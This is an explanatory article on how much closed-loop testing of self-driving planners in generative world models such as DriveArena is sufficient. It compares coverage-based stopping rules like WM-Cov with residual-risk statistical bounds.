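# When Is Closed-Loop Testing of Self-Driving Systems in Generative World Models Enough?

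## Testing a driving system inside a generated world

A self-driving system uses data from cameras and other sensors to decide where the car should go. Developers test such systems on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe scenario-based testing as the widely adopted approach, in which the tester sets up a traffic situation, usually in simulation, and observes how the system handles it. This approach is attractive because dangerous situations are rare on real roads and nobody can responsibly stage them there.

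Developers have recently begun to generate these situations with world models, which are learned models that predict how a scene develops. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) formally define a world model as a mapping from a current state and an action to a probability distribution over future states. If the state is a street and the action is a turn of the wheel, the model can serve as a test environment in which the driving software acts and the model generates what follows. The driving software is called the planner under test, and the simulated car it controls is called the ego vehicle.

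### Open loop, replay and closed loop

Open-loop scoring is the easiest way to test a planner. The planner receives a recorded drive frame by frame and proposes a path for each one. A program scores each proposal, for instance by how far it is from what the human driver did, and the recording continues whatever the planner proposes. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveArena*, point out two weaknesses. Public recordings consist largely of simple straight-ahead driving, so a planner can score well by continuing straight ahead. Errors also cannot build up, because no proposal ever takes effect, so a planner that drifts steadily towards the kerb starts every frame back in the middle of the lane.

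Replay is only partly closed-loop, because the planner moves the ego vehicle but the other road users follow recorded or scripted paths. *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (DoNews, 2026), a Chinese trade column, notes that the car can change its strategy but the surrounding traffic will keep to its original routes. If the planner brakes where the recorded driver did not, the car behind runs into it, a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided. Replay can also make a planner look better than it is, since a recorded driver who gave way will do so again however badly the ego vehicle behaves.

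In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change what it receives next. Ideally, they affect both the sensor images and how other road users behave.

Switching from open-loop to closed-loop testing can reverse which planner scores higher. Yang and colleagues tested two published planners, UniAD and VAD, on four routes. Both are neural networks that turn camera images into a planned path. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and combined collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. VAD scored higher than UniAD in open loop (0.683 to 0.636) but lower in closed loop (0.534 to 0.667). Four routes are too few to rank the planners, but they are enough to show that an open-loop score is a poor substitute for letting the planner drive.

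### Hand-built, reconstructed and generated worlds

A closed loop needs a simulator that can respond, and developers have three main ways of making one.

Engineers can build the simulated world by hand. CARLA, a widely used example, runs modelled streets and vehicles in a game engine. The program tracks every object's position and can detect collisions exactly. But the images look artificial, and a planner trained on real camera footage may make mistakes for that reason alone. Other hand-built simulators, such as SUMO, move traffic around a road network without producing images.

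Reconstruction software turns footage from a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene, then renders it from the ego vehicle's simulated position. The result is photorealistic near the original path but degrades further away, because the cameras never captured what would be visible from there. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports visual breakdowns when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one. NVIDIA adds that it is difficult to incorporate new scene content or substantially different conditions into reconstructions.

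A generative world model, by contrast, can produce streets that nobody filmed and change the weather at a prompt, because it has learned from large amounts of video. This flexibility comes with lower reliability. Wang and colleagues list the recurring defects: objects appear or vanish without cause, geometry drifts over long runs, and identical actions lead to different visual consequences at different times. They attribute these defects to the models' sampling from visual patterns in their training data instead of solving equations of motion.

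In the same survey, only 6 of 163 papers presenting world models described a system that a user could query, while it ran, for the state of individual objects or for physical parameters. This matters to testers because, if a simulator returns only video, someone has to work out from the pixels whether the ego vehicle touched a pedestrian. One remedy is to have a conventional program keep track of where everything is and a generative model produce the images.

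### One cycle of DriveArena

The open research platform DriveArena divides the work this way. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2024) give the timing of each step in *DriveArena*, the preprint of the later conference paper.

1. The Traffic Manager, a traffic simulator, holds the road map and the position of every vehicle. It moves the background cars with explicit planning algorithms and updates the scene ten times per simulated second.
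2. Every half second of simulated time it sends the current layout to WorldDreamer, a diffusion model, meaning one that produces images by removing noise step by step. WorldDreamer receives the lanes and the boxes around each vehicle as they would fall on each camera's image. It also receives a text prompt for such things as weather and time of day, its own previous images, and the ego vehicle's movement since then. It returns a set of pictures covering the car's surroundings.
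3. The planner, UniAD or VAD, takes in the pictures and returns a trajectory: six points that the ego vehicle should pass through over the next three seconds.
4. The Traffic Manager fills in the path between those points, moves the ego vehicle along it, moves the other cars in response, and checks for collisions. The new layout goes to WorldDreamer, and the cycle repeats.

The run ends when the ego vehicle completes its route, crashes or leaves the road.

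Two features of DriveArena's design affect what we can conclude from a run. First, the simulator records crashes from the Traffic Manager's geometry, while the planner receives only WorldDreamer's images. If WorldDreamer fails to draw a car that the Traffic Manager has placed in the lane, the log will show a collision with a vehicle the planner could not have detected. That apparent failure would be an artifact of the test setup. Second, the generative model determines how the world looks, but hand-written rules rather than learned models control the background drivers. Yang and colleagues chose explicit algorithms partly because these can produce a wider range of uncommon and unsafe traffic.

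### From a script to a scenario family

A test might involve an unprotected left turn, which in a country that drives on the right means turning across oncoming traffic with no green arrow to hold that traffic back. A conventional script might have an oncoming car travel at a fixed 50 km/h and reach the junction four seconds after the start. Every planner then encounters the same car at the same moment.

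In a closed-loop simulator, the same request can produce different tests for different planners. One planner edges into the junction, the oncoming driver slows, and the turn is over in a few seconds. A more cautious planner waits at the line while the oncoming car passes at full speed. By the time the next gap opens, a pedestrian has stepped onto the crossing, which the first planner never had to deal with.

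Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, a method for deciding which generated runs count as evidence, conclude that a scenario in such a simulator is a family of possible runs. They define the scenario family by a test intent together with a map, a route, a starting state, environmental conditions, a policy governing the background traffic, a prompt, and a distribution of random seeds. Each run is one member, and its record is a trace:

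τᵢ = Rollout(G, F(q), πₑ, zᵢ)

Here G is the simulator, F(q) the family for test intent q, πₑ the planner and zᵢ the seed. The planner and the seed are both inputs, so changing either one can change the trace. A failure is therefore evidence about the planner that produced it, and another planner may never meet the same situation. For the same reason, a list of requests does not show what took place. Some of the requests that Cui and colleagues made to DriveArena left only partial traces.

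### What it means for a set of tests to suffice

Every driving system has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for. For the left turn, the ODD might include city junctions with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day and by night, in dry weather, rain or fog. A scenario is a particular situation within those limits. Coverage is the share of the relevant conditions that the tests have included.

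Suppose a tester distinguishes three kinds of weather, two lighting conditions, two sizes of gap in the oncoming traffic, and a crossing with or without a pedestrian, which makes 24 combinations. If the tester requests all of them, requested coverage is 100%. If the simulator produces only 18, because some prompts for rain yield a dry street and some pedestrians never appear, realised coverage is 75%. If 12 of those 18 occur in runs fit to count as evidence about the planner, valid coverage is 50%, so the same campaign could be reported as having 100% or 50% coverage.

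None of these percentages alone justifies ending the tests. That requires a criterion of test adequacy, an idea from software engineering. In 1975, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked what a set of tests must satisfy for success on it to imply that a program has no errors. They said a criterion must be reliable, meaning that all test sets meeting it agree on whether the program passes. It must also be valid, meaning that for any faulty program, at least one test set meeting the criterion exposes the fault. If a criterion has both properties, a faulty program will fail every test set that meets it, so passing any one of them shows that the program has no errors. In practice, testers can seldom establish both properties.

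In a 1997 survey of the field, Hong Zhu, Patrick Hall and John May distinguished two uses of an adequacy criterion. It can serve as a stopping rule that returns yes or no, or as a measure that returns a degree, such as the percentage of a program's branches that the tests have executed.

Branch coverage works because the program's text is fixed and it is clear whether each test ran a given branch. In a generated world, however, nobody can list everything that might happen at a junction, and the generated run may not be the one the tester requested. To judge adequacy, Cui and colleagues therefore ask how many traces of one planner in one scenario family a tester needs before the accumulated evidence supports stopping.

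Existing rules leave much of this open. According to Song and colleagues, the industry's SOTIF standard, which covers hazards that arise even when no component has failed, sets a goal of testing all relevant scenarios, especially critical ones. Someone still has to decide when that goal has been met. European Union rules also require manufacturers to validate any simulation tools they use.

### Current use in industry

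Companies that run or supply driverless cars already work this way. In February 2026 Waymo introduced its World Model, built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose model Genie 3. The model generates both camera images and lidar data (laser distance measurements) and responds to driving actions. Engineers can also alter the road layout, the weather or the behaviour of other road users. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado and an elephant in the road, which are too rare for any fleet to record in useful numbers.

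NVIDIA's OmniDreams, from June 2026, uses much the same loop as DriveArena. The driving model Alpamayo 1 chooses an action, the program AlpaSim updates the ego vehicle's state, and OmniDreams generates the next few camera frames. NVIDIA says OmniDreams can generate behavior as well as appearance, such as pedestrians whose movements change as the ego vehicle approaches or stops.

Baidu followed with Apollo World on 3 November 2026. *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) reports that the system's AI-driven cars and pedestrians react to the vehicle, and that a test can cover a complete trip. Baidu already uses the system to validate its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, and its chief driving architect, Liang Wang, calls a world model "an examiner of autonomous-driving safety". *Let AI Train AI, Baidu First Reveals Apollo World Model* (Gasgoo, 2026) sets out Baidu's own criteria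 for such a model. The past must determine the future, and the world must respond to outside actions. The model's quality is then graded on physical accuracy, stability over long runs and speed. These criteria assess the simulator and don't specify how much simulated driving is enough.

There will be no shortage of it. Baidu puts Apollo World's output at up to 100,000 km a day, which Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) relays as equal to about three years' work for a test car with a safety driver. (That assumes a car covering some 90 km a day.) Lucia gives the average road testing for each new version of the driving model as more than 700,000 km, a distance that Apollo World could generate in little more than a week. But a distance includes the runs in which the rain never came and the crashes that the simulator caused, so it cannot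 tell the tester when to stop. Four answers compete to do that:

1. Testing is enough when further valid runs stop adding new conditions or new kinds of failure.
2. Testing is enough when the tester can show, with stated confidence, that the remaining probability of failure lies below an acceptable limit.
3. No amount of testing is enough until someone has accredited the simulator, that is, established that it is fit for the particular use.
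4. Testing is enough when results in the simulator match the planner's results on the road.

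## The first answer: enough when new valid runs stop adding anything

A tester has a good reason to stop once further runs add nothing new. Cui and colleagues built WM-Cov, published in August 2026, around this idea. It takes records from a separate simulator such as DriveArena, identifies which runs count as evidence, and tracks how much each one adds to the evidence already collected.

At the start of a campaign, the tester writes down the test intent, the scenario family, the planner and the conditions that the runs must include. The simulator then performs some runs. WM-Cov converts each run's record into a common format, compares what happened with what the tester asked for, attaches a validity label and updates its totals. If the totals still show gaps, the tester uses the next runs for the prompts, seeds or routes that have not yet produced what was asked for.

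### What to count, and for which planner

Cui and colleagues reject the number of videos generated, prompts used or collisions logged as measures of sufficiency, although simulators make these totals very easy to report. A thousand videos of a left turn may all show nearly the same turn. A prompt doesn't guarantee a complete result, and 56 of their 360 requests to DriveArena left only a partial trace. A logged collision may be a simulator error or a repeat of a crash already recorded.

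The objection to raw totals is older than generative simulators. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review from a European research project, restates two requirements that the software safety researcher Rob Alexander and colleagues set for any coverage measure. Testers must be able to express it as a percentage and to reach 100% in practice. Kilometres driven and scenarios simulated don't meet these requirements because both can grow without limit, nor does the number of failures found, because nobody knows how many there are to find.

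Cui and colleagues instead count a trace only if the tester knows which condition was requested, what interaction took place, whether the run was valid, and which remaining gap in coverage the trace helps to fill. If the tester cannot learn from the simulator which prompt, seed, route and planner produced a trace, any claim to have tested enough is weak.

Testers also keep a separate count for every planner and scenario family, because a failure is evidence only about the planner that produced it. To test a second planner, the tester has to run the scenario family again with that planner in control. A dangerous condition, such as a short gap in the traffic combined with a pedestrian on the crossing, may also be dangerous for the second planner, but the first planner's failure doesn't count as a failure of the second.

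Applied strictly, this standard requires a lot of testing, because developers often change their driving software and each release counts as a new planner with no evidence of its own. Cui and colleagues leave for future work how far results carry over from one planner to another.

### Requested, realised and valid conditions

WM-Cov compares three sets of conditions: those the tester requested (Req), those that occurred in the runs (Real), and those that occurred in at least one valid run (Val). Vertical bars denote the number of conditions in a set, and ∩ denotes the conditions that two sets share.

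Suppose a tester requests 12 conditions for the left turn. The runs contain 10 conditions, of which 9 were on the list. The tenth is a cyclist riding beside the car, whom nobody asked for. After the defective runs have gone, 7 conditions remain, of which 6 were on the list. The measures then come out as follows:

- Requested-to-realised coverage = |Req ∩ Real| / |Req| = 9/12 = 75%
- Realised-to-valid coverage = |Val| / |Real| = 7/10 = 70%
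- Valid coverage = |Req ∩ Val| / |Req| = 6/12 = 50%

Low requested-to-realised coverage means the simulator is not producing the requested conditions, and the tester might reword the prompts or try other seeds. Low realised-to-valid coverage means the conditions appear, but in runs too defective to use, so the map or the generator needs repair. Valid coverage is the share of the original list tested in valid runs, here half. The cyclist raises realised-to-valid coverage slightly but not valid coverage, so extra cyclists cannot make up for missing fog.

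These measures record only whether a condition occurred. Rain in one valid run counts for as much as rain in fifty.

### Six labels for a run

This stopping rule depends on which runs are valid. WM-Cov gives each run one of six labels. The table gives examples of these labels for the left turn.

| Label | Counts as evidence? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid failure | Yes | The planner turns across a plausible oncoming car and hits it |
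| Valid safety-critical event | Yes | The planner clears the oncoming car by half a metre |
| Valid safe run | Yes, for coverage | The planner waits for a gap and completes the turn |
| Duplicate failure | To a limited extent | The same collision happens again with another seed |
| Conditioning failure | No | The tester asked for rain and the street stayed dry |
| Artifact or invalid run | No | The planner brakes hard because the map has a break in the road |

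Two runs that look equally alarming can therefore get different labels. A collision after another driver plausibly fails to give way is valid because it is evidence about the planner, while an emergency stop at a disconnected piece of map is invalid because it is evidence about the map. WM-Cov stores a short reason with every label so that others can check the decision.

Duplicates get limited credit because a repeated failure still happened, but it does not reveal a new weakness. WM-Cov counts each repeated pattern once when it measures the variety of failures. The decision to stop testing therefore depends partly on how auditors separate new failures from repeated ones. If an auditor labels two different faults as the same, new failure modes will seem to run out too early. The auditors of WM-Cov's labels disagreed most about this distinction.

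### Single and pairwise coverage

WM-Cov describes each trace by a few features: driving conditions, interaction type, risk level, behaviour, failure mode (if any) and validity label. Single-feature coverage checks whether each value of each feature has occurred. Pairwise coverage checks whether each pair of values has occurred together. This stricter measure is useful because dangerous situations tend to come from a combination of context and behaviour. A campaign with one rainy afternoon and one dry night has covered both "rain" and "night", but it hasn't tested whether the planner can detect a pedestrian on a wet road in the dark.

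The left turn has 24 combinations of weather, light, gap and pedestrian. Three well-chosen runs can include every value of each factor, and six can include every pair of values from different factors. Pairwise coverage is thus a compromise. It catches problems that depend on two factors but may miss one that needs rain, darkness and a short gap all at once.

Those minimums assume the tester gets exactly what they requested. With a generative simulator, the tester may need several attempts to get one of the six runs, and must check which pairs each finished run contains.

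### Choosing which runs to keep

A simulator can produce far more runs than anyone can examine. WM-Cov therefore scores each candidate trace τ against the set T of traces already selected:

s(τ|T) = βᵣR(τ) + β_qQ(τ) + β_cΔC(τ|T) − βₘM(τ|T) − βₐA(τ)

R is the risk in the run, and Q is its realism. ΔC is the valid coverage the run would add, M is its redundancy with what the tester already has, and A is the risk that it is an artifact. The β terms are nonnegative weights that the tester chooses to set how much each consideration matters. WM-Cov selects the candidate with the highest score, recalculates the scores that depend on the selected set, and repeats until the budget runs out.

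Suppose all the weights are 1 and WM-Cov must choose among three candidates. The first is a violent collision very similar to an earlier one. It has risk 0.95, realism 0.85, new coverage 0, redundancy 0.9 and artifact risk 0.05, so it scores 0.85. The second is a crash in which a car appears from nowhere in the junction. It has risk 1.0, realism 0.4, new coverage 0.2, redundancy 0 and artifact risk 0.9, so it scores 0.7. The third is a near miss with a pedestrian in fog. It has risk 0.6, realism 0.9, new coverage 0.2, redundancy 0.1 and artifact risk 0.05, so it scores 1.55. WM-Cov selects the near miss, although it has the lowest risk of the three.

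The exact weights made little difference when Cui and colleagues tried 16 combinations of the coverage and artifact weights on a pool of traces they had built to imitate a world model's output. Every combination gave the same coverage, 76 or 77 valid failures out of 100 selected traces, and no artifacts. The choice of weights could still affect the result on other pools.

The same approach can guide a live simulator, where the tester has to choose the next prompt, seed or route. This is harder because nobody knows how risky or realistic a run will be before it happens. The comparisons of selection methods all drew on finished pools.

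### The stopping rule

A tester using WM-Cov may stop when all of these conditions hold:

1. Over a recent window of runs, valid coverage has hardly grown.
2. Over the same window, few or no new valid failure modes have appeared.
3. The confidence interval around the planner's estimated failure probability is narrow.
4. The share of artifacts stays below a set limit.
5. No condition that the test intent requires remains open.

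If the budget runs out first, the tester reports how much adequate evidence the campaign gathered and does not claim it was enough.

The main conditions are that coverage stops growing and new failure modes stop appearing, but neither is safe to rely on without the other conditions. A generator that breaks down halfway through a campaign and produces only artifacts will also stop adding valid coverage and failure modes. Both curves will flatten, and only the limit on artifacts lets the tester identify the cause. Similarly, if a simulator cannot produce fog, coverage will level off with fog still missing. The requirement that nothing essential remain open keeps the tester from mistaking that plateau for completion.

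A planner can meet the condition on failure probability and still fail often, because a narrow interval only means that the tester knows the failure rate with some precision. If a planner crashes in 200 of 400 randomly drawn runs, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 45% to 55%. A tester who considers that narrow enough can stop, with plenty of evidence that the planner is dangerous. WM-Cov's rule determines when the tester has learned enough about a planner in one scenario family. Whether to put that planner on the road is a separate decision, which requires a limit on the failure rate.

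### Stopping at 66 traces

Cui and colleagues tested the stopping rule on a scenario family from their imitation world-model traces. When they selected traces using WM-Cov's score, the campaign stopped after 66 traces, none of them artifacts. When they selected for new coverage alone, it stopped after 109, some of which were artifacts or otherwise invalid. When they selected for risk alone, it stopped early and covered only a narrow range of valid conditions.

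The study applied only part of the rule. Cui and colleagues describe stopping the campaign when valid coverage and new valid failure modes had levelled off and the artifact rate was within bounds, which is the point the figure of 66 refers to. They do not mention an interval around the failure probability or a check for required conditions that were still open.

Even if the tester had drawn 66 runs at random and seen no failures, a 95% confidence interval would still have included failure rates of up to 4.4%. The 66 runs were also not random. WM-Cov selects risky traces more often, so the share of failures among the selected traces will overstate how often the planner fails. To satisfy the failure-probability condition, a tester needs a separate random sample from the scenario family or a way to correct for the selection, and either could take far more than 66 runs.

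Selecting for coverage alone took 43 more traces than the shorter campaign, but it also reached a higher final valid coverage. Stopping at 66 traces was efficient if the extra conditions were peripheral, but a mistake if one of them was a pedestrian at night. Requiring that no essential condition remain open would have distinguished these cases.

The campaign that selected for risk kept sampling the same dangerous part of the scenario family and stopped after finding nothing new there. A plateau depends on where the tester has looked as well as on how much there is to find, which is one reason to be careful about what to conclude from saturation.

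### The adequacy report

At the end of a campaign, WM-Cov produces an adequacy report instead of a single pass mark. The report gives coverage growth, the valid failures and how many distinct failure modes they represent, the realism of the runs, and the number of duplicates and artifacts. It also shows whether a large number of crashes came from many kinds of failure or from repeats of the same kind.

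It also includes a measure called valid-evidence precision:

precision = VF / (VF + AI)

VF is the number of valid failures, and AI is the number of artifacts and other invalid runs. In one comparison, a coverage-only selection of 100 events from a traffic simulator contained 17 valid failures and 58 artifacts or invalid events, a precision of 17/75, or 23%. WM-Cov's selection from the same events contained 99 valid failures and no artifacts, a precision of 100%.

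The formula covers less than its name suggests. It leaves out 25 further events in the coverage-only selection that were valid and dangerous but had not ended in a confirmed failure. Counting them as valid evidence would raise the figure from 23% to 42%. The formula also leaves out valid safe runs, even though WM-Cov's labels allow them to count toward coverage.

This omission matters most for a good planner. In a campaign of 200 runs, the planner might handle 199 situations without trouble while the simulator spoils one. Almost all of these runs are sound evidence, but because none is a valid failure, the precision is 0/(0 + 1), or zero. Without the spoiled run, precision would be 0/0, which is undefined. Precision is useful for judging how many of the failures a tester finds are valid, but it doesn't measure how much of a campaign is admissible, so a safety case would also need the share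 of all runs that were valid.

### Earlier coverage criteria

Testers of driving systems relied on coverage well before WM-Cov, largely because statistical proof takes more scenarios than developers can feasibly compute. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), which proposes a catalogue of driving behaviours to test, cites earlier work showing this and describes coverage criteria as tractable proxies.

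One such criterion uses tags. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, sort recorded traffic into scenario categories, such as another car cutting in, and tag each scenario with details, such as a vehicle to the left. For every pairing of a tag L with a category C, they count the matching scenarios, N(L,C), and compare the count with a required number n:

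coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L,C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The sum runs over all pairings. Taking the smaller of n and N(L,C) prevents a plentiful pairing from compensating for a scarce one. If n is 10, a pairing with four matching scenarios gets four tenths of the credit, and a pairing with ten or ten thousand gets full credit. WM-Cov's coverage ratios have no required number n, since they count one valid occurrence as enough.

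de Gelder and colleagues applied the measure to drone recordings of German motorways, from which they extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories. With 18 tags and n set to 10, coverage was 100%. But the tags described only surrounding cars and trucks and what they were doing, so recordings without a single pedestrian could get full marks. A second measure showed how much depends on the list. Only about 75% of the recorded moments fell into any of the ten categories, and adding one more category, for driving with no vehicle ahead, would have brought this to 100%.

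Tags describe what is around the car, while Laurent, Klikovits and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter Coverage for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems under Uncertainty*, look at the planner's decisions. Many planners choose a path using explicit rules and numerical settings, such as the smallest gap in which the car may turn. A scenario covers one of these parameters if changing the parameter's value changes the result of the simulation. A left turn on an empty road comes out the same whatever the minimum gap is, so it does not cover that parameter. Because simulation results vary slightly from run to run, Laurent and colleagues repeat each test and check statistically that the difference is not just this variation.

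Parameter coverage can reveal that a long list of varied scenarios never exercised some part of the planner's decision-making. WM-Cov would not detect this because it uses only traces. Parameter coverage is much harder to apply to neural planners such as UniAD and VAD, whose millions of weights do not correspond to recognisable driving decisions. Chodowiec, Irvine and colleagues (2026) propose defining scenario coverage by combining the ODD with the driving system's behaviour.

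Stopping at saturation also has precedents. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* describes an earlier method of counting distinct sequences of manoeuvres in recorded traffic until the count levels off. Because nobody knows the final level in advance, users can't calculate what percentage of the sequences they have recorded, and they struggle to tell when they have enough data. WM-Cov avoids this problem partly by listing the required conditions beforehand. No such list exists for failure modes, so testers can only observe that new ones have become rare.

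### Does better coverage find more faults?

A coverage criterion is worth following only if tests that satisfy it are good at exposing faults. Researchers can check this by planting known faults in a driving program and seeing which tests reveal them.

In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) tested situation coverage on a simple simulated vehicle. They divided the possible situations into 216 cells, using features such as the distance between the destination and the nearest obstacle. Their program generated 20,000 road maps and ran only those that fell into an empty cell, which filled about 80% of the cells. In a comparison using seven planted faults and equal computing effort, this method had only a very slight advantage over random testing. Hawkins and Alexander thought it would probably be more valuable for mature software, whose remaining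 faults are harder to trigger. But when Proma and Alexander (2023) repeated the comparison at a simulated road junction under varied environmental conditions, their version of situation coverage had no advantage over random generation.

*Towards Reliable AI* (2023) introduces measures of how diverse a set of driving tests is and how well it covers the possibilities. These measures correlated strongly with the number of bugs the tests found in simulation, but such a correlation cannot establish what score is high enough to stop testing.

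Cui and colleagues have not tested WM-Cov with planted faults. Their comparisons show that its selection score keeps artifacts out while retaining a reasonable range of conditions. They don't show that a campaign that satisfies the stopping rule would have caught a known fault, the property an adequacy criterion most needs. The researchers also say that their evidence sets no universal number of runs and does not establish that testing has been sufficient for safety.

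Manufacturers may soon have to defend a coverage target of their own. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received draft Regulation No. 185, on the approval of automated driving systems, on 28 July 2026. The regulation will be considered adopted unless countries that belong to the underlying agreement block it within six months of the notice. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post from a company that sells coverage tools, quotes the relevant clauses. Manufacturers must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" by which they judge coverage of the ODD. They may measure coverage by the scenarios they feed into a test and the driving abilities the system demonstrates during it. This is close to Cui and colleagues' separation of requests from results, except that the results here are what the driving system did, not whether the requested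 rain appeared. The quoted clauses set no numerical target and require only "reasonable" coverage, which the assessors will have to interpret.

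## The second answer: enough when the remaining chance of failure is bounded

A tester can test every condition on a coverage list without learning how often the planner will crash in service. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) therefore base the stopping rule on residual risk, so that testing may stop when the remaining probability of failure is low enough for the assessors to accept. They argue that coverage records which situations the tests included but doesn't translate into an estimate of how safe the system is. They also consider coverage figures partly arbitrary, because someone has to divide continuous quantities such as speed and distance into bands.

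### Failure probability per scenario

Zhao and colleagues start from θ, the probability that the planner fails in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. The assessor chooses what counts as failure, such as a crash or a near miss. To draw scenarios this way, a tester needs an operational profile, which gives the frequency of each kind of situation. The ODD may include left turns at night without specifying that they make up, say, one in every 200 situations the car meets.

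Suppose the tester divides the ODD into scenario families that don't overlap and leave nothing out. A random scenario belongs to family i with probability Opᵢ, and within that family the planner fails with probability θᵢ. The chance of both is the product of the two. Since every scenario belongs to exactly one family, the products add up to the total:

θ = θ₁Op₁ + θ₂Op₂ + … + θₙOpₙ

An invented planner with four families shows how this sum can differ from the impression that coverage gives.

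| Scenario family | Share of operation | Failure probability | Contribution to θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000090 |
| Crossing a junction on green | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000009 |
| Unprotected left turn | 0.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000009 |
| Pedestrian stepping out in fog | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 0.000010 |

The total is 0.000118, and following another car accounts for 76% of it. With 100 valid runs in each family, the tester covers all four and can expect about one failure with the pedestrian in fog, but has only a 1% chance of seeing any failure in car-following. Repairing the fog fault completely would reduce θ by about 8%. Halving the car-following failures, which the tests would probably miss, would reduce it by 38%.

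Software engineers met this problem decades ago. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each would cause a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. A single fault that appears every five years causes as many failures as a thousand of these. A campaign can therefore end with a long list of repaired faults and a car that is hardly any safer. (A fleet of 5,000 cars in constant use would still meet each 5,000-year fault about once a year, so a fault that kills people is worth repairing even if it is this rare.)

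### Seeking out trouble or sampling the road

Zhao and colleagues use the same quantity to compare two ways of testing. In mile-based testing, the car drives on real roads or in simulation and meets situations as often as they occur in use, while scenario-based testing concentrates on difficult ones. They give both methods the same number of tests, t, and calculate the risk left after engineers fix whatever the tests revealed.

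To keep the algebra short, they assume that the planner has one fault, which causes failure in a proportion q of real scenarios, and that a single detection is enough to remove it. Mile-based testing misses the fault with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected remaining failure probability is q(1 − q)ᵗ. In scenario-based testing, each test in family i exposes the fault with probability dᵢ, so the expected remaining failure probability is q times the product of (1 − dᵢ) over all tests.

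The first example is a fault that affects all families equally, such as a perception error that can happen anywhere. Every chosen scenario has the same probability d of exposing it, so scenario-based testing leaves a risk of q(1 − d)ᵗ after t tests. This is lower than the risk left by mile-based testing only if d is greater than q. If q is 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 mile-based tests leave 37% of the original risk. The same number of scenario-based tests leaves 5% if the scenarios expose the fault three times as often, and 61% if they are badly chosen and expose it half as often.

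In the second example, the fault occurs in only one family, and scenario-based testing divides the tests equally among the families. With 20 families and 2,000 tests, each family gets 100. If the planner fails in 2% of unprotected left turns, which make up 0.5% of real driving, mile-based testing would include only about ten left turns and leave 82% of the risk, while scenario-based testing would leave 13%. If the same fault were instead in car-following, and car-following made up half of real driving, mile-based testing would include about 1,000 car-following tests and almost certainly find the fault. Scenario-based testing would still run 100 and leave 13% of the risk.

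Neither method is always better. In the second example, which one is better depends on whether the faulty family's share of real driving is smaller or larger than its 5% share of the tests. A tester who doesn't know where the fault lies can't work this out beforehand, which is a good reason to use part of a simulation budget for ordinary driving, even if most of it looks uneventful.

### How much a clean record proves

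Suppose a planner passes n scenarios drawn at random from the operational profile. If its true failure probability were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

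p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean runs, the failure probability could therefore still be as high as about 3%, and after 3,000, about 0.1%. For car-following in the table, 3% is 300 times the true failure probability. The bound holds no matter how many failure modes remain undiscovered, but only if the runs are independent and come from the operational profile. It doesn't hold for near-identical runs or for runs that a tester chose because they were risky.

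ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, includes the same reasoning for distance driven. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reconstruct its example, an emergency braking system that may brake when nothing is there. The acceptable rate A comes from traffic statistics, as the number of rear-end collisions divided by the distance people drive. If unwanted braking occurs independently at a constant rate A, the chance of seeing none over a distance τ is e^(−Aτ). This chance must be no greater than α, the risk the tester will tolerate of passing a system that is too dangerous. The shortest sufficient distance is therefore

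τ = −ln(α)/A

If the acceptable rate is one event per million kilometres, 95% confidence requires 3.0 million kilometres without an event, and 99% requires 4.6 million. The 67% level that Betschinske and colleagues report from the standard's example requires 1.1 million. They say the required distance grows by a factor of 4.6 between 67% and 99%, but the formula gives 4.2; a factor of 4.6 would fit a starting level of 63%. The standard doesn't require a particular confidence level, so a developer could shorten the test by choosing a lower one.

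A more defensible way to shorten the test distance is to account for how often needless braking leads to a collision. If only one in ten instances does, the acceptable rate of needless braking is ten times higher and the distance ten times shorter, but the developer then needs evidence for the one-in-ten figure.

A single event before the end means that the system has failed the test. Engineers may have to modify it, and they must start a new test from zero. They can't keep driving until the record looks better, because that gives a dangerous system more chances to pass by luck. They may allow for one event if they decide to before they begin, but they must then drive 4.7 million kilometres instead of 3.0 million. These rules matter especially in a generated world, where running another thousand seeds takes little effort and a tester who keeps trying will eventually get a long enough run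 without an event from almost any planner.

Even ten million simulated tests can be too few to bound the rate of a very rare outcome. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) considers a situation that occurs on most journeys and sets the acceptable rate of the most serious outcomes at one in ten million tests, based on fatal crashes in the UK. A planner exactly at that limit would complete ten million tests without such an outcome with probability (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000, or about 37%, so a clean run of that length doesn't show that the planner's rate is below the limit. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about thirty million clean tests. Two such outcomes in ten million tests wouldn't prove the planner too dangerous either, because a planner exactly at the limit would have two or more about a quarter of the time.

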